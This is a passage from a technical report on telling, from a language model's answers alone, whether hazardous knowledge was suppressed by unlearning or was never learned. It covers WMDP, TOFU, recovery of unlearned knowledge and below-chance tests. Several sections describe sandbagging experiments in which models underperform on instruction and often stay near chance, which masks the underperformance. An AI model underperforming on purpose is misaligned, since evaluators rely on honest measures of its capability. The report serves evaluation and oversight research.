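# How to tell from a language model's answers whether knowledge was suppressed or never learned

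## What suppressed and never-learned knowledge mean

Large language models learn most of their factual knowledge from their training text. A model that fails questions on a topic may never have learned it, or its developer may have trained it to forget or withhold what it had learned. The difference matters most for knowledge that could help someone make a weapon or break into a computer network, because suppressed knowledge can come back.

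Suppose a developer announces that it removed such a topic from the training data (data filtering), and an outside evaluator finds that the model fails questions on the topic. The failure is equally consistent with filtering and with training on all the data followed by corrective training at the end. The evaluator can send questions and read the answers, sometimes along with the probabilities the model assigns to them, but has no access to the data or to the model's internals. Documentation rarely settles the question. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) lists several leading developers that mention filtering harmful content, and notes that none gives precise details of what it removed, how, how much, or how it checked the result.

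Dingeto (2026), in *A Lie Detector Test for Language Models*, argues that behaviour alone cannot show whether a model is concealing knowledge or lacks it, because both can produce the same wrong answer. This is clearly true of a single wrong answer, but less obvious for several hundred answers, where suppressed and never-learned knowledge might leave different patterns. In this report, a sign is a pattern offered as evidence of suppression, and a false alarm is a sign that appears in a model that never learned the topic.

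### Four histories behind a wrong answer

Suppose a novelist named Maren Oduya was born in a town called Tallow Bay (both invented for this example), and a model gives the wrong town as her birthplace. The mistake could have arisen in at least four ways.

Never-learned knowledge covers facts that are absent from the training data and facts that are too rare in it for the model to learn. The data may have contained nothing about Oduya, either by accident or because a filter removed it. Or it may have mentioned her birthplace only once, in a regional newspaper, and the model didn't learn it from that one mention. A model probably won't know a fact that rare, but it might. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) suggests that a model may well answer questions about a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article. Filters can also make a fact rare by removing most, but not all, of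 the documents that contain it. The keyword filter that O'Brien and colleagues built caught about 98% of the relevant documents in a labelled test and missed the rest.

In the third history, the model learned where Oduya was born, and the developer then applied unlearning, further training meant to remove chosen knowledge from a finished model. In the fourth, the developer used refusal training, which teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves its knowledge in place. A refusal-trained model usually declines openly, though it may deflect or give a poor answer. *Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2024) shows how little refusal training removes. In its tests, a version of Meta's Llama-3-8B with ordinary refusal training complied with 12.4% of harmful requests when testers put them plainly, and with 84.9% under one kind of attack.

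Knowledge is suppressed if the model learned it, a developer later trained the model to forget or withhold it, and some usable part of it remains. The last condition is needed because unlearning might in principle remove all of the knowledge.

### How unlearning changes a model

Unlearning starts from two collections of text: a forget set, holding the material to remove, and a retain set, holding material the model should keep. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2027), in *Large Language Model Unlearning Under the Microscope*, write the general objective as

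forget loss + λ × retain loss

where a loss is a number that training drives down and λ sets the weight of the retain set. They sort twelve methods into three families according to the forget loss. In the formulas below, p is the probability that the model in training gives to the original answer, and p₀ is the probability that the untouched model gave to it. Likewise h and h₀ stand for internal activity, the list of numbers that a middle layer of the network computes while it processes a text.

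The most direct family lowers the probability of the original answer. Gradient difference, or GradDiff, does so with the loss

GradDiff: (average of log p over the forget set) − (average of log p over the retain set)

Ordinary training raises log p for correct answers. GradDiff keeps that rule for the retain set and reverses it for the forget set. The trouble is that log p has no lower limit, so training goes on pushing long after the answer has disappeared. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, studied the forget half of this loss by itself and found that the model's general ability soon collapsed and its answers turned to gibberish. Their remedy, NPO, has a floor:

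NPO: (2/β) × average of log(1 + (p/p₀)^β) over the forget set

Here β is a setting the developer chooses. Differentiating the formula shows that NPO applies the same push as the reversed training, multiplied by 2(p/p₀)^β / (1 + (p/p₀)^β). At the start, p equals p₀ and the factor is 1. With β = 1, the factor falls to about 0.02 once p has dropped to a hundredth of p₀, so training has almost stopped lowering that answer's probability.

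Text from models in this family should therefore range from broken to readable. Maini and colleagues print an answer from a close relative of GradDiff that begins sensibly and ends by repeating the word "running". NPO gives more sensible text, but *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) describes a "squeezing effect" in which much of the probability taken from the forgotten answer moves to paraphrases of it. A model might then stop naming Tallow Bay and still describe the place. On multiple-choice questions, a method that trains a model away from the correct answer could also make the model choose it less often than guessing would.

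A second family scrambles internal activity. RMU, short for representation misdirection for unlearning, and circuit breaking are its best-known members:

RMU: average of ‖h − c·u‖² over the forget set

Circuit breaking: max(0, cosine similarity of h and h₀) on harmful text

In RMU, u is a random vector and c is a constant that scales it up, so training pushes the model's activity on the forget set towards a meaningless point. Circuit breaking has no target point. Its loss uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Training turns the new activity away from the old only until their cosine similarity reaches 0. Zou and colleagues found that a random target was neither necessary nor the best choice.

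Both formulas change the input that later layers receive whenever the topic comes up, and neither contains an answer, so the damage should affect every kind of question about the topic. Free-text answers should become incoherent or, in some models, turn into refusals, and multiple-choice answers should look like guesses.

The remaining family trains a substitute answer. IDK training uses the loss

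IDK: −(average of log p("I don't know") over questions from the forget set)

which is ordinary training with a new answer key. Maini and colleagues used a hundred wordings of the admission. The result should be a fluent and rather uniform profession of ignorance.

Erasure of language memory, or ELM, is subtler. Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues (2024), in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models*, have the untouched model assess each text twice, once after a prefix that presents the writer as an expert on the topic and once after a prefix that presents a novice. They then train the model by cross-entropy, the usual measure of mismatch between two sets of probabilities, towards this target:

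ELM target: proportional to p₀(text) × [p₀(text | novice) / p₀(text | expert)]^η

η controls the strength. Suppose a sentence about beekeeping can continue with a precise technical word or a vague one, and the untouched model gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. After the expert prefix the split is 80 to 20, and after the novice prefix it is 20 to 80. With η = 1, the precise word gets 0.6 × 0.2/0.8 = 0.15 and the vague word gets 0.4 × 0.8/0.2 = 1.6. When these values are rescaled to add up to one, the precise word's probability falls from 60% to about 9%.

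Fan and colleagues group ELM with IDK training and call its outputs refusal-like, but ELM's loss trains the model to write fluent text at a beginner's level, not to refuse. In theory, this makes ELM the hardest of these methods to distinguish from ignorance. However, its target is a trained model's imitation of a novice, which may differ from what a model without the data would write.

Test scores do little to separate the families. On the biology questions of a standard test, Gandikota and colleagues measured 64.4% for the model Zephyr-7B before unlearning, 30.5% after RMU and 29.7% after ELM. Guessing would score 25%. The models' writing differed more. Its perplexity, measured with a second language model, was 24.8 after RMU and 10.9 after ELM, compared with 6.0 originally (lower means more predictable). On Llama-3-8B the perplexity gap disappeared, but RMU had also removed far less from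 that model, leaving a score of 49.4%.

### Two test sets

Most of the evidence on unlearning comes from two collections of questions, which represent rather different situations.

The biology questions just mentioned come from the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a public stand-in for hazardous knowledge that Li, Pan and colleagues published in *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024). Academics and consultants wrote four-option questions on material close to hazardous knowledge, at least two experts checked each question, and the team removed anything sensitive. An early version had 4,157 questions. *Distinguishable Deletion* (2026) gives the current sizes as about 1,270 questions in biology, 1,990 in computer security and 408 in chemistry. The chance level, the score expected from random guessing, is 25%.

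Li and colleagues reason that a model with a low WMDP score probably lacks the knowledge needed to help with misuse. This inference is reasonable for a model that nobody has trained to fail, but much weaker for an unlearned model, because the developer was aiming for a low score. Li and colleagues acknowledge this gap. They searched the internal activity of their unlearned models for remaining knowledge, because a model may know more than its answers show.

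TOFU uses facts that exist nowhere else. Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 invent 200 authors and write 20 questions and answers about each. Researchers train a model on all 200 and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors are fictitious, researchers can train a second copy of the model on only the authors that the first is supposed to keep, and it will know nothing about the others. This copy is called a never-trained reference model, or retain-only oracle, and it shows how the model answers questions about authors it never learned. Before any training on the authors, Llama-2-7B's answers already scored 0.36 out of 1 for overlap with the correct wording, presumably because a good answer repeats much of the question. After training, they scored 0.98.

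Models learn TOFU facts in a short burst of training just before unlearning, whereas they learn WMDP facts from ordinary training on a huge amount of text. Fan and colleagues found that the extra burst lowers a model's ability to follow instructions before any unlearning starts. A sign that works on TOFU may partly reflect how shallowly the model learned the facts, so it may not carry over to hazardous biology.

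### A reference case for real ignorance

For some time, WMDP had no counterpart to the retain-only oracle, because making one requires training a language model from scratch without the topic. O'Brien and colleagues did this for biology. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) on 500 billion tokens (word fragments) of general web text, then on 50 billion tokens of selected material with more science and instruction.

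The filter has up to two stages. The first uses a blocklist of 6,178 technical terms, which a language model extracted from 15,231 papers related to the WMDP biology questions, and flags any document containing two or more of these terms. Many flagged documents are harmless biology, so the second stage uses a small classifier trained to recognise the unwanted ones and keeps the rest. The strong filter skips the second stage and discards every flagged document, which removes 8.42% of the general text and 9.36% of the selected material. The main "weak" filter uses the blocklist alone on the general text and adds the classifier for the selected material, where it discards 4.96%. Filtered models train on slightly more than one pass through their smaller datasets, so that every model trains on the same number of tokens.

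The team compared the filtered models with an unfiltered model of the same design, trained long enough to score above 50% on the WMDP biology questions so that it had knowledge the filtered models could lack. They also applied circuit breaking to the unfiltered model and to filtered ones. This comes close to a controlled experiment on distinguishing suppressed knowledge from knowledge that was never learned. One model was never trained on most of the relevant documents, while another was trained on them and then had its internal activity scrambled, and both have the same architecture and amount of training. If a supposed sign of suppression appears in both, it is a false alarm in the filtered model. The team also prepared cloze questions, which score each candidate answer by its probability as a continuation, without showing the options together. Filtering and circuit breaking rank differently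 on cloze questions than on multiple-choice ones.

The models are a limited basis for comparison because they cover one topic at one size and are weak by current standards. None was trained to be a chat assistant, so they cannot show how an assistant would express a lack of knowledge. Filtering is also never complete, so the "ignorant" models retain some fragments of the topic.

### When knowledge counts as erased

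Researchers disagree about when unlearned knowledge is gone, so the same model may have lost the knowledge by one definition but not by another. Dingeto counts knowledge as erased if no prompt, password or trigger recovers it while the model's weights, its trained parameters, stay fixed. By this test, RMU and NPO erase knowledge, whereas circuit breaking only conceals it. Dingeto does not dispute that light further training can restore some of what unlearning removed.

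*Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (2024) tests whether knowledge remains in the weights after unlearning. In its experiments, further training recovered at least 88% of a model's earlier accuracy on facts from its original training. This held for every tested method, including RMU, that had left the model's other abilities in good shape. On this view, the knowledge was still in the weights but hidden. Other work sets stricter standards. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (2026) requires the information to be gone from internal activity as well as from outputs. Shankar and colleagues reserve "true forgetting" for a model equivalent to one retrained without the forget set, a standard that no method in their survey meets.

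The prompt test suits a model that people can reach only through a company's servers, because users normally can't change its weights. However, finding no prompt that works shows only that the prompts tried so far have failed. The test also gives different results for RMU and circuit breaking, two methods with very similar losses, which suggests that the result depends a good deal on the particular model and triggers.

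The training test suits models that anyone can download and modify. Enough training can teach any model anything, so the test depends on how quickly the knowledge returns. If it returns much faster than a model never trained on the subject could learn it, it was probably still there. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of training on the forbidden subject, while circuit breaking failed even after training on unrelated text.

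Knowledge counts as suppressed if either prompting or retraining can recover some of it. An RMU model that recovers after brief retraining has suppressed knowledge even if no prompt ever brings it out. An evaluator who sees only answers cannot retrain the model, which limits what they can conclude. Gibberish on a single topic may be good evidence that somebody trained the model to forget that topic, but it does not establish how much knowledge remains.

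### What a sign is worth

A sign that nearly every suppressed model shows may still be worthless, if ignorant models show it too. Its value lies in a ratio, known in statistics as the likelihood ratio:

share of suppressed models that show the sign ÷ share of never-learned models that show it

Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of suppressed models show some sign and 5% of never-learned models do. The sign is then 12 times as likely in a suppressed model. An evaluator who started at even odds and sees the sign now has odds of 12 to 1, or a probability of about 92%, that the model's knowledge is suppressed. An evaluator who had good reason to trust the developer and started at 10% now has odds of 12 to 9, or only about 57%. The absence of the sign is evidence against suppression. It occurs in 40% of suppressed models and 95% of never-learned ones, a ratio of 0.42, which lowers a probability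 of 50% to about 30%.

The 60% can mislead because it is an average over methods. If the sign appears in 95% of models with scrambled activity and 25% of models trained with ELM, and the two groups are equally common, the average is 60%. But the ratio is 19 for scrambling and 5 for ELM, and the evaluator does not know which method the developer used, if any. Multiplying the ratios of two signs can also mislead. If both signs come from the same damage, as garbled text and random-looking choices might, the second adds little evidence to the first.

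The false-alarm rate is usually the less reliable number, because few models are known never to have learned the knowledge in question. O'Brien and colleagues released five fully trained filtered models without further safeguards. If a sign appears in none of them, its measured false-alarm rate is zero and the ratio looks infinite. But a sign with a true false-alarm rate of 45% would be absent from all five about one time in twenty. Even that calculation treats the models as independent, though they share most of their training data.

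## Working out what an ignorant model would score

The simplest sign of suppression is a score lower than an ignorant model would get, so an evaluator needs to estimate that score. For four-option questions, evaluators usually use 25%, the score expected from picking letters at random. But a model that knows nothing about the topic can often guess the answer from the options, so it may score higher.

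### Clues in the options

O'Brien and colleagues found that always picking the longest answer scores 46% on the WMDP biology questions, presumably because the writers needed extra words to make the right answer fully accurate. In *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) measured a lower score, 44.0%, for gemma-2b-it, a small Google model, before any unlearning.

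Answer options can give away the right answer in ways other than their length. *BenchMarker* (2026) describes a question whose options are Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. Someone who never sees the question can pick the soda can because it is the only drink, or because the question is probably about recycling. Sometimes the question and the right answer share a word. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) cites a WMDP computer-security question about a setting called "max_len", where only the right answer mentions a length.

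O'Brien and colleagues made two repairs. For the first, they showed three larger models only the answer options, without the question. Llama 3.3 70B got 54.7% right, Llama 4 Scout got 51.4% and OLMo 2 32B got 50.1%. They then set aside the 405 questions that all three had guessed correctly, which left 868.

These 868 questions are harder to guess, but they still contain clues. Subtracting the 405 from each model's total shows that Llama 3.3 got 33.5% of the remaining questions right without seeing them, and the other two got 28.7% and 26.8%. A stronger model might do better. Ovcharov tried a similar repair on a Ukrainian exam for judges in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026). Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 38.3% on the exam's 11,990 questions from the options alone. Ovcharov removed the questions it guessed most reliably, and its score on the remaining 8,128 fell to 20.4%. GPT-5.6,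 which played no part in the selection, still got 51.5% of them right from the options alone.

Some of this guessing relies on knowledge of the subject. A wrong option in a law exam may misstate a statute, and a model that knows the statute can reject that option without reading the question. Something similar seems to happen in biology. On the 405 questions that O'Brien and colleagues set aside, their unfiltered model scored 73.3%, while the models trained on strongly and weakly filtered data scored 49.1% and 56.8%. Removing biology from the training data should have made little difference if the models were using only surface clues. So the first repair also discards questions that measure knowledge.

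The second repair uses cloze questions, which hide the options. Each candidate answer gets this score:

cloze score: log p(answer | question) ÷ length of the answer

Each answer's score is divided by its length, because short answers would otherwise tend to score higher for having fewer words to predict. The answer with the highest score counts as the model's choice. For Maren Oduya, the evaluator would ask where she was born and compare the score of "Tallow Bay" with those of three other towns. O'Brien and colleagues dropped 197 questions that only work when the options are visible, such as those offering "all of the above", and kept 1,076.

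### Is a chance-level score suspicious?

A capable model that never learned a topic should still score above 25% on a guessable test if it can use clues. A score of exactly 25% would then suggest that something is stopping it from using them. Scrambled internal activity could do this by preventing the model from comparing the options.

EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, which describes O'Brien and colleagues' baseline model and related models, includes scores that can be used to test this idea. Some of the models had circuit breaking plus latent adversarial training, in which the developers disturbed the model's internal activity during training so that the safeguard would hold under attack.

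| Model | 868 guess-resistant questions | 1,076 cloze questions |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 42.97% | 36.34% |
| Weak filter | 33.99% | 26.77% |
| Strong filter | 35.37% | 24.44% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking | 29.49% | 29.09% |
| Unfiltered, circuit breaking and adversarial training | 27.42% | 24.44% |
| Strong filter, circuit breaking | 25.00% | 26.12% |

The multiple-choice scores support this idea. Random guessing on 868 questions would score between about 22% and 28% in 95% of attempts. All five fully trained filtered models score well above that range, from 34.0% to 38.0%, while circuit breaking lowers the unfiltered model's score to 29.5%, or 27.4% with adversarial training. A cut-off at 30% would separate the two groups perfectly, but a good cut-off is easy to find after seeing the scores of a few closely related models.

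The difference disappears on the cloze questions, where the strong filter and circuit breaking with adversarial training both score 24.44%. If the filtered models' higher multiple-choice scores came from leftover knowledge of the topic, some of the advantage should have remained on the cloze questions. Most of it probably comes from seeing the options side by side.

On the full set of 1,273 biology questions, which has more clues, the gap should be wider. Models trained with the strong and weak filters scored 39.9% and 41.2%. Zephyr-7B, which knew more to begin with, scored only about 30% after either RMU or ELM. The ELM result is surprising because ELM is supposed to produce a convincing novice, and a real novice of that size would probably score about ten points more, though this estimate is rough because it compares different models. Computer security has no filtered model for comparison,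 so nobody knows what an ignorant model would score on those questions. *Forgetting to Forget* (2025) reports that Zephyr-7B fell from 40.7% to 27.9% on them after RMU and to 30.1% after NPO.

A chance-level score can also be a false alarm. The last model in the table never saw most of the relevant documents, yet it scores exactly 25%, because circuit breaking stops a model from using clues whether or not it has any knowledge to suppress. On this test, a developer who filters the data and then adds a safeguard as a precaution would wrongly appear to have suppressed knowledge, as would one whose model is too weak to use the clues.

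### Position bias

A weak model often has a position bias, meaning it prefers a particular option letter regardless of what the option says. An evaluator can expose this bias by asking every four-option question four times, with the right answer in each position in turn. Suppose a model ignores the content and answers A 70% of the time and each other letter 10% of the time. It will score 70% when the right answer is always A and 10% in the other three rounds. The four scores add up to 100%, so their average is 25%, and any average above 25% must come from the content of the options.

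This correction can change how we interpret a score. With the questions hidden, Llama 3.1 8B scored 29.2% on Ovcharov's exam, but it answered A on 92% of the questions, and that habit alone would have earned 28.7%. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model used clues.

In models answering normally, the bias is usually smaller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, moved the right answer through all four positions on MMLU, a general-knowledge test covering 57 subjects. The gap between the best and worst positions was 15.3 percentage points for Qwen3-1.7B, 6.6 for Qwen3-8B, 8.1 for DeepSeek-V4 and 3.6 for GPT-5.2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning cut Qwen3-1.7B's gap to 5.1 points. The gap can be larger in other languages. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese, even with step-by-step reasoning.

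*Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (Cacioli, 2026) found that rotating the order of ten answer options changed the accuracy of three small models by less than one point, although one chose option E much more often when told to underperform. A model can favour one option even in normal use. In an earlier experiment, reported in *Below-Chance Blindness* (Cacioli, 2026), Phi-3.5-mini chose option J 18.8% of the time, compared with 10% for an even spread.

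A model with nothing to go on may fall back on one letter whether it forgot the topic or never learned it, so a strong preference for one letter does not by itself show suppression. In Farrell and colleagues' experiment, gemma-2b-it answered A on 62% of the WMDP biology questions after RMU, up from 25%. But Llama 3.1 8B answered A even more often in Ovcharov's experiment, where only the question was missing.

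A letter preference that appears on the missing topic but not on a topic the model knows well could come from ignorance alone. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes an experiment by Tamba on four commercial models, which found detectable position bias only where accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Above that range, the models got nearly everything right, so a preference for one letter could rarely affect their answers.

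### Choosing the questions

A failure is informative only if the model would normally have known the answer. The evaluator should start with questions that several models of about the same size and date answer correctly, and leave out questions about anything discovered after the suspect model's training data ends. Even similar models can score differently. On the 868 guess-resistant questions, O'Brien and colleagues measured 64.6% for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, 58.3% for OLMo-2 7B and 52.4% for Gemma-3 4B.

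Questions that every comparable model gets right can include ones that are easy to guess. Reordering the options helps a little. Farrell and colleagues kept only questions that a model answered correctly in all 24 possible orders, which cut gemma-2b-it's 560 correct answers to 172. This removes lucky guesses and position bias, since a model that always answers A is right in only six of the 24 orders. It doesn't remove the length clue, because the longest answer is still the longest in any order. The evaluator also needs to test the model on the options alone, with the question hidden.

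Matched controls are questions on other topics that are as hard for comparable models as the questions on the topic in doubt. If the suspect model does as well as its peers on the controls but much worse than they do on the topic in doubt, general weakness can't explain the gap. The controls should include neighbouring subjects, and the longest option should be the right answer about as often as it is in the questions on the topic in doubt. O'Brien and colleagues used school and college biology as one control and the non-biology parts of MMLU as another.

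Questions about invented facts show how a model answers when it cannot know, but models can sometimes guess these answers too. *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) found that a TOFU retain-only oracle often gave correct answers about invented authors it had never seen, perhaps because the authors resemble one another. Test writers can prevent this by writing four equally plausible answers to each question and choosing the "correct" one at random. The expected score is then at most 25% for any model, and a higher score points to a leak or a fault in the test.

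Multiple-choice questions about invented facts, with deliberate clues to the right answer, would be more revealing. If the suspect topic were beekeeping, the evaluator could invent a hive disease and make the right answer the longest option. A model that never learned beekeeping should use that clue about as well as it does on other subjects. If a model uses the clue on every subject except beekeeping, it has probably had some training aimed at that topic.

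### Choosing a reference model

The best comparison is a model trained the same way but on data with the topic filtered out, because only the filtering can explain a difference in the scores. The filter may also remove practice with multiple-choice questions, however. O'Brien and colleagues checked this by taking a filtered and an unfiltered model that were already trained and training both further on about 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Scores on the guess-resistant questions rose by about two points for both, so lack of practice doesn't explain the gap.

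Because filters are imperfect, a filtered sibling knows a little too much about the topic and too little about related subjects. It is also expensive to train. O'Brien and colleagues did their training runs under a computing contract worth $476,000, and their models were far smaller than the leading ones. Outsiders can't make a sibling of a company's model without its training data.

*Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) uses a version that needs less computation. It trains a finished small model further on two sets of invented facts, then repeats the same training on another copy with one set left out. The match is very close, but only for facts the model learned at the end of its training.

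An older model is a useful baseline when the facts are newer than the model, because it can't have learned them. It may have learned older facts. It may also be worse at using clues, in which case it will score lower than a modern ignorant model would, and a suppressed model's low score will look normal by comparison.

A smaller model of the same date has the same weakness and usually more position bias. A small model isn't necessarily ignorant, either. Gemma-3 4B scored 61.0% on the full set of WMDP biology questions, compared with 52.8% for O'Brien and colleagues' larger unfiltered model, probably because Gemma was trained on far more data.

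### When the test supplies the answer

Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that many unlearning tests can mislead in either direction, because the test adds information or because the result depends on the task's format.

They first question tests that retrain the model. They trained Phi-1.5, a model older than TOFU, on multiple-choice questions about some of the TOFU authors, and its accuracy improved on authors it had never been trained on. An evaluator who saw the same improvement in an unlearned model could easily mistake it for recovered knowledge.

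Prompts can also add information. Some tests search by computer for a 100-token string that raises the model's score when placed before every question. Feng and colleagues calculate that such a string can hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than the 1,430 or so needed to specify the right answers in a 55% score on WMDP biology. They then optimised a string on a copy of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct that had memorised the test. Placing that string before the questions raised the original model's score from 39.9% to 53.8%.

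The bit count is not very persuasive, because a search that uses fewer than ten questions has no direct access to the answers to the others, however much the string could hold. The experiment is better evidence, because the copy had memorised those answers. But the string may only have drawn out knowledge the original model already had, or made it better at guessing.

Added information can't explain every recovery either. Feng and colleagues themselves cite an experiment by Łucki and colleagues in which unlearning with RMU lowered a model's score on WMDP biology from 64.4% to 29.9%, and training on five samples from the retain set then raised it to 62.4%. Five samples of permitted text can hardly have taught the model that much.

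But one of O'Brien and colleagues' failed experiments supports the critique. The team trained their filtered models on biology papers that another model had rewritten to be false, hoping to make the filtered models more ignorant. Instead, the models' scores on the topic often rose. False papers shouldn't teach true answers, and the team suspects that the training made the models better at exploiting clues.

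The objection about format is harder to answer. For one unlearned model and one optimised string, Feng and colleagues report a score of 53.9% based on the letter of the answer and 26.3% based on its text. They recommend that evaluators limit and disclose how much information a test adds, and report results in several formats.

Plain questions give the model very little information. Worked examples in the prompt give it more, but they don't always help. In Li and colleagues' position-bias experiments, five examples increased Qwen3-1.7B's gap from 15.3 to 56.9 points. If there is a reference model that was never trained on the knowledge in question, the evaluator can give it the same test, and any improvement it shows cannot be recovered memory.

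## Testing for scores below chance

A score near 25% on a four-option test is consistent with both ignorance and suppression, but ignorance does not easily explain a score far below 25%. Suppose an evaluator asks several hundred questions about Maren Oduya, each with four equally plausible answers. A model that never learned anything about her should pick the right answer about a quarter of the time. If the model being tested picks it only a tenth of the time, its training has steered it away from the right answers, which is possible only if it has some information about which answers are right.

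### A test for feigned memory loss

Psychologists have long used this argument to identify people who fake memory loss or brain damage. In a forced-choice test, the examinee chooses between two answers and guesses if unsure. Someone with a genuine impairment gets about half the questions right, while someone faking may choose wrong answers on purpose and score lower. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes a version for defendants who say they cannot remember a crime. The questions concern details from police reports or witness statements, and the wrong answers are plausible.

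*Towards Solving the Riddle of Forgetting in Functional Amnesia* describes Mrs X, who took a 50-question test of this kind three times and got 26, 15 and 23 right. Someone guessing would get 15 or fewer right about once in 300 attempts, so the probability of guessing at least one score that low in three attempts is about 1%. This is good evidence, but not proof, that she recognised some of the right pictures and chose the wrong ones instead.

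The *American Academy of Clinical Neuropsychology (AACN) 2021 consensus statement on validity assessment* interprets a score significantly below chance as deliberate avoidance of the right answer. It warns against concluding from any other single failed test that someone is faking. A score this low is rarely a false alarm, because genuine impairment can reduce a score only to chance. Any further drop would have to come from bad luck, and the examiner controls how likely that is to cause a false alarm by choosing the cut-off.

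However, many people who fake do not score below chance. *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders* (Orthey, Vrij and colleagues, 2019) reports that in laboratory studies, the tests detect 40% to 60% of people told to fake and correctly clear about 95% of genuine performers. Around 45% to 50% of the fakers guess what the test is for and mix right and wrong answers to score near chance. Below-chance scores may be even rarer in clinics. Among 470 patients in the United States and Canada, nobody scored below chance on either of two forced-choice tests, although some patients failed three other checks for faking. How hard the test looks also seems to affect the rate. *Rates of below-chance performance in forced-choice symptom validity tests* (Greve, Binder and Bianchini, 2009) reports that 1,032 people undergoing forensic assessment produced more below-chance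 scores on sections that looked harder.

Orthey and colleagues tried to catch people who mix right and wrong answers. They asked students to fake red-green colour blindness on a test that involved picking the green square from a pair 100 times. Their total scores did not distinguish them from simulated guessers, but the students switched between right and wrong answers too often, as people usually do when they try to look random. This method probably won't work on language models, because evaluators usually ask each question in a separate conversation, so the model cannot adjust an answer to its earlier ones.

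### How low the score must be

On the 868 guess-resistant biology questions, a model that guesses at random has these expected results:

expected number right: 868 × 0.25 = 217

standard deviation: √(868 × 0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 12.8

A model that guesses at random will get 187 or fewer right in just under 1% of attempts. A score of 187, or 21.5%, is therefore the highest that counts as significantly below chance at the 1% level.

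Suppose a model deliberately misses a share s of the questions and guesses on the rest. Its expected number right is 217 × (1 − s), which falls to the cut-off of 187 when s is about 14%. At that share, the score will still be above the cut-off about half the time by chance. The model must deliberately miss about 22% of the questions, or roughly 190, for the test to detect this 95% of the time.

These figures are too optimistic, because a real model does better than guessing on the questions it does not deliberately miss. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models got about 34% of these questions right, or 295. Such a model would have to miss 37% of the questions deliberately to reach the cut-off on average. Their unfiltered model got 43% right and would have to miss half. Short tests are much less sensitive. With 100 questions, the cut-off is 14 right, and even a model that otherwise guesses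 would have to miss 44% deliberately.

An evaluator could instead test whether the score is significantly below 34%. That would catch more suppressed models, but general damage can also lower a score to 25%. To score reliably below 25% on fair questions, a model needs information about the answers.

### Models told to underperform

In his preregistered *Below-Chance Blindness* experiment, Cacioli tested whether small language models fall below chance when a prompt tells them to do badly. He used Qwen-2.5-7B, Llama-3-8B and Phi-3.5-mini, and 500 questions each from physics, law, psychology and economics. Every question had ten options, so guessing would score 10%. The models answered all the questions under four conditions, for a total of 24,000 answers:

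- an ordinary request to answer
- an instruction to underperform deliberately, as if the model were much weaker
- one of three instructions to answer in an unusual way, such as choosing the option least likely to be correct
- a warning that examiners would scrutinise the answers closely

Cacioli decided in advance that the idea would be worth pursuing if at least three of the twelve combinations of model and subject fell significantly below 10% under the instruction to underperform. None did, and the lowest score was 15.6%, for Llama-3-8B on law. Qwen and Phi mostly did not follow the instruction, repeating their ordinary answers on 61% to 89% of the questions, depending on the subject.

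Llama-3-8B followed the instruction to do badly mainly by changing which letters it chose. It picked E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%, compared with about 10% each in ordinary use. As a result, its accuracy on physics questions whose right answer was E rose by 32.7 percentage points.

When told to choose the least likely option, Qwen's accuracy fell to between 2.4% and 12.0%, depending on the subject, and Phi's fell to between 3.0% and 8.4%. Llama-3-8B stayed above 10% in all four subjects even with this instruction. Four of Qwen and Phi's eight scores, each based on only about 167 questions, are low enough to meet the strict threshold that Cacioli set for the main test. So Qwen and Phi could often identify the right answer and avoid it, but did not treat "underperform" as an instruction to do so.

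The options had stayed in a fixed order, so the model might have chosen E and F because the wrong answers there were tempting. Cacioli therefore ran a second experiment in which he rotated each question's ten options by a random number of places. Under the instruction to underperform, Llama-3-8B chose E for 51.2% of the questions in the original order and 49.9% after the rotation. Cacioli's preregistered test was stricter and required the model to choose the same letter both times on more than half of the questions. It did so on only 37.3%, which made the formal result ambiguous. But the overall bias toward E was clear, as the model scored 72.1% when the right answer was at E and 4.3% when it was at A.

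A further experiment gave two Llama models the most explicit instruction, to work out the right answer and then choose a different one. Cacioli (2026), in *Instruction Complexity Induces Positional Collapse in Adversarial LLM Evaluation*, reports that Llama-3-8B chose option I on 99.9% of the questions and scored 9.9%, almost exactly chance. Both models also chose I every time when the prompt contained only the answer format and no question. The instruction was probably too complicated for them.

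These experiments show that a model can underperform without falling below chance, but they provide less evidence about stronger models. A current leading model could easily work out the right answer and avoid it if told to. The experiments also test how a model responds to a prompt, whereas unlearning changes the model itself.

Patterns across questions can sometimes reveal underperformance that the total score does not show. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) uses a statistic called person-fit, which is extreme when a model's right and wrong answers do not match its overall ability, such as when it misses easy questions but gets hard ones right. With the cut-off set to give 10% false alarms, person-fit detected models that underperformed selectively but largely missed those that underperformed uniformly. Comparing a model's results with its own honest results did reveal uniform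 underperformance, but an outside evaluator usually has no honest results for an unlearned model.

### Do unlearned models score below chance?

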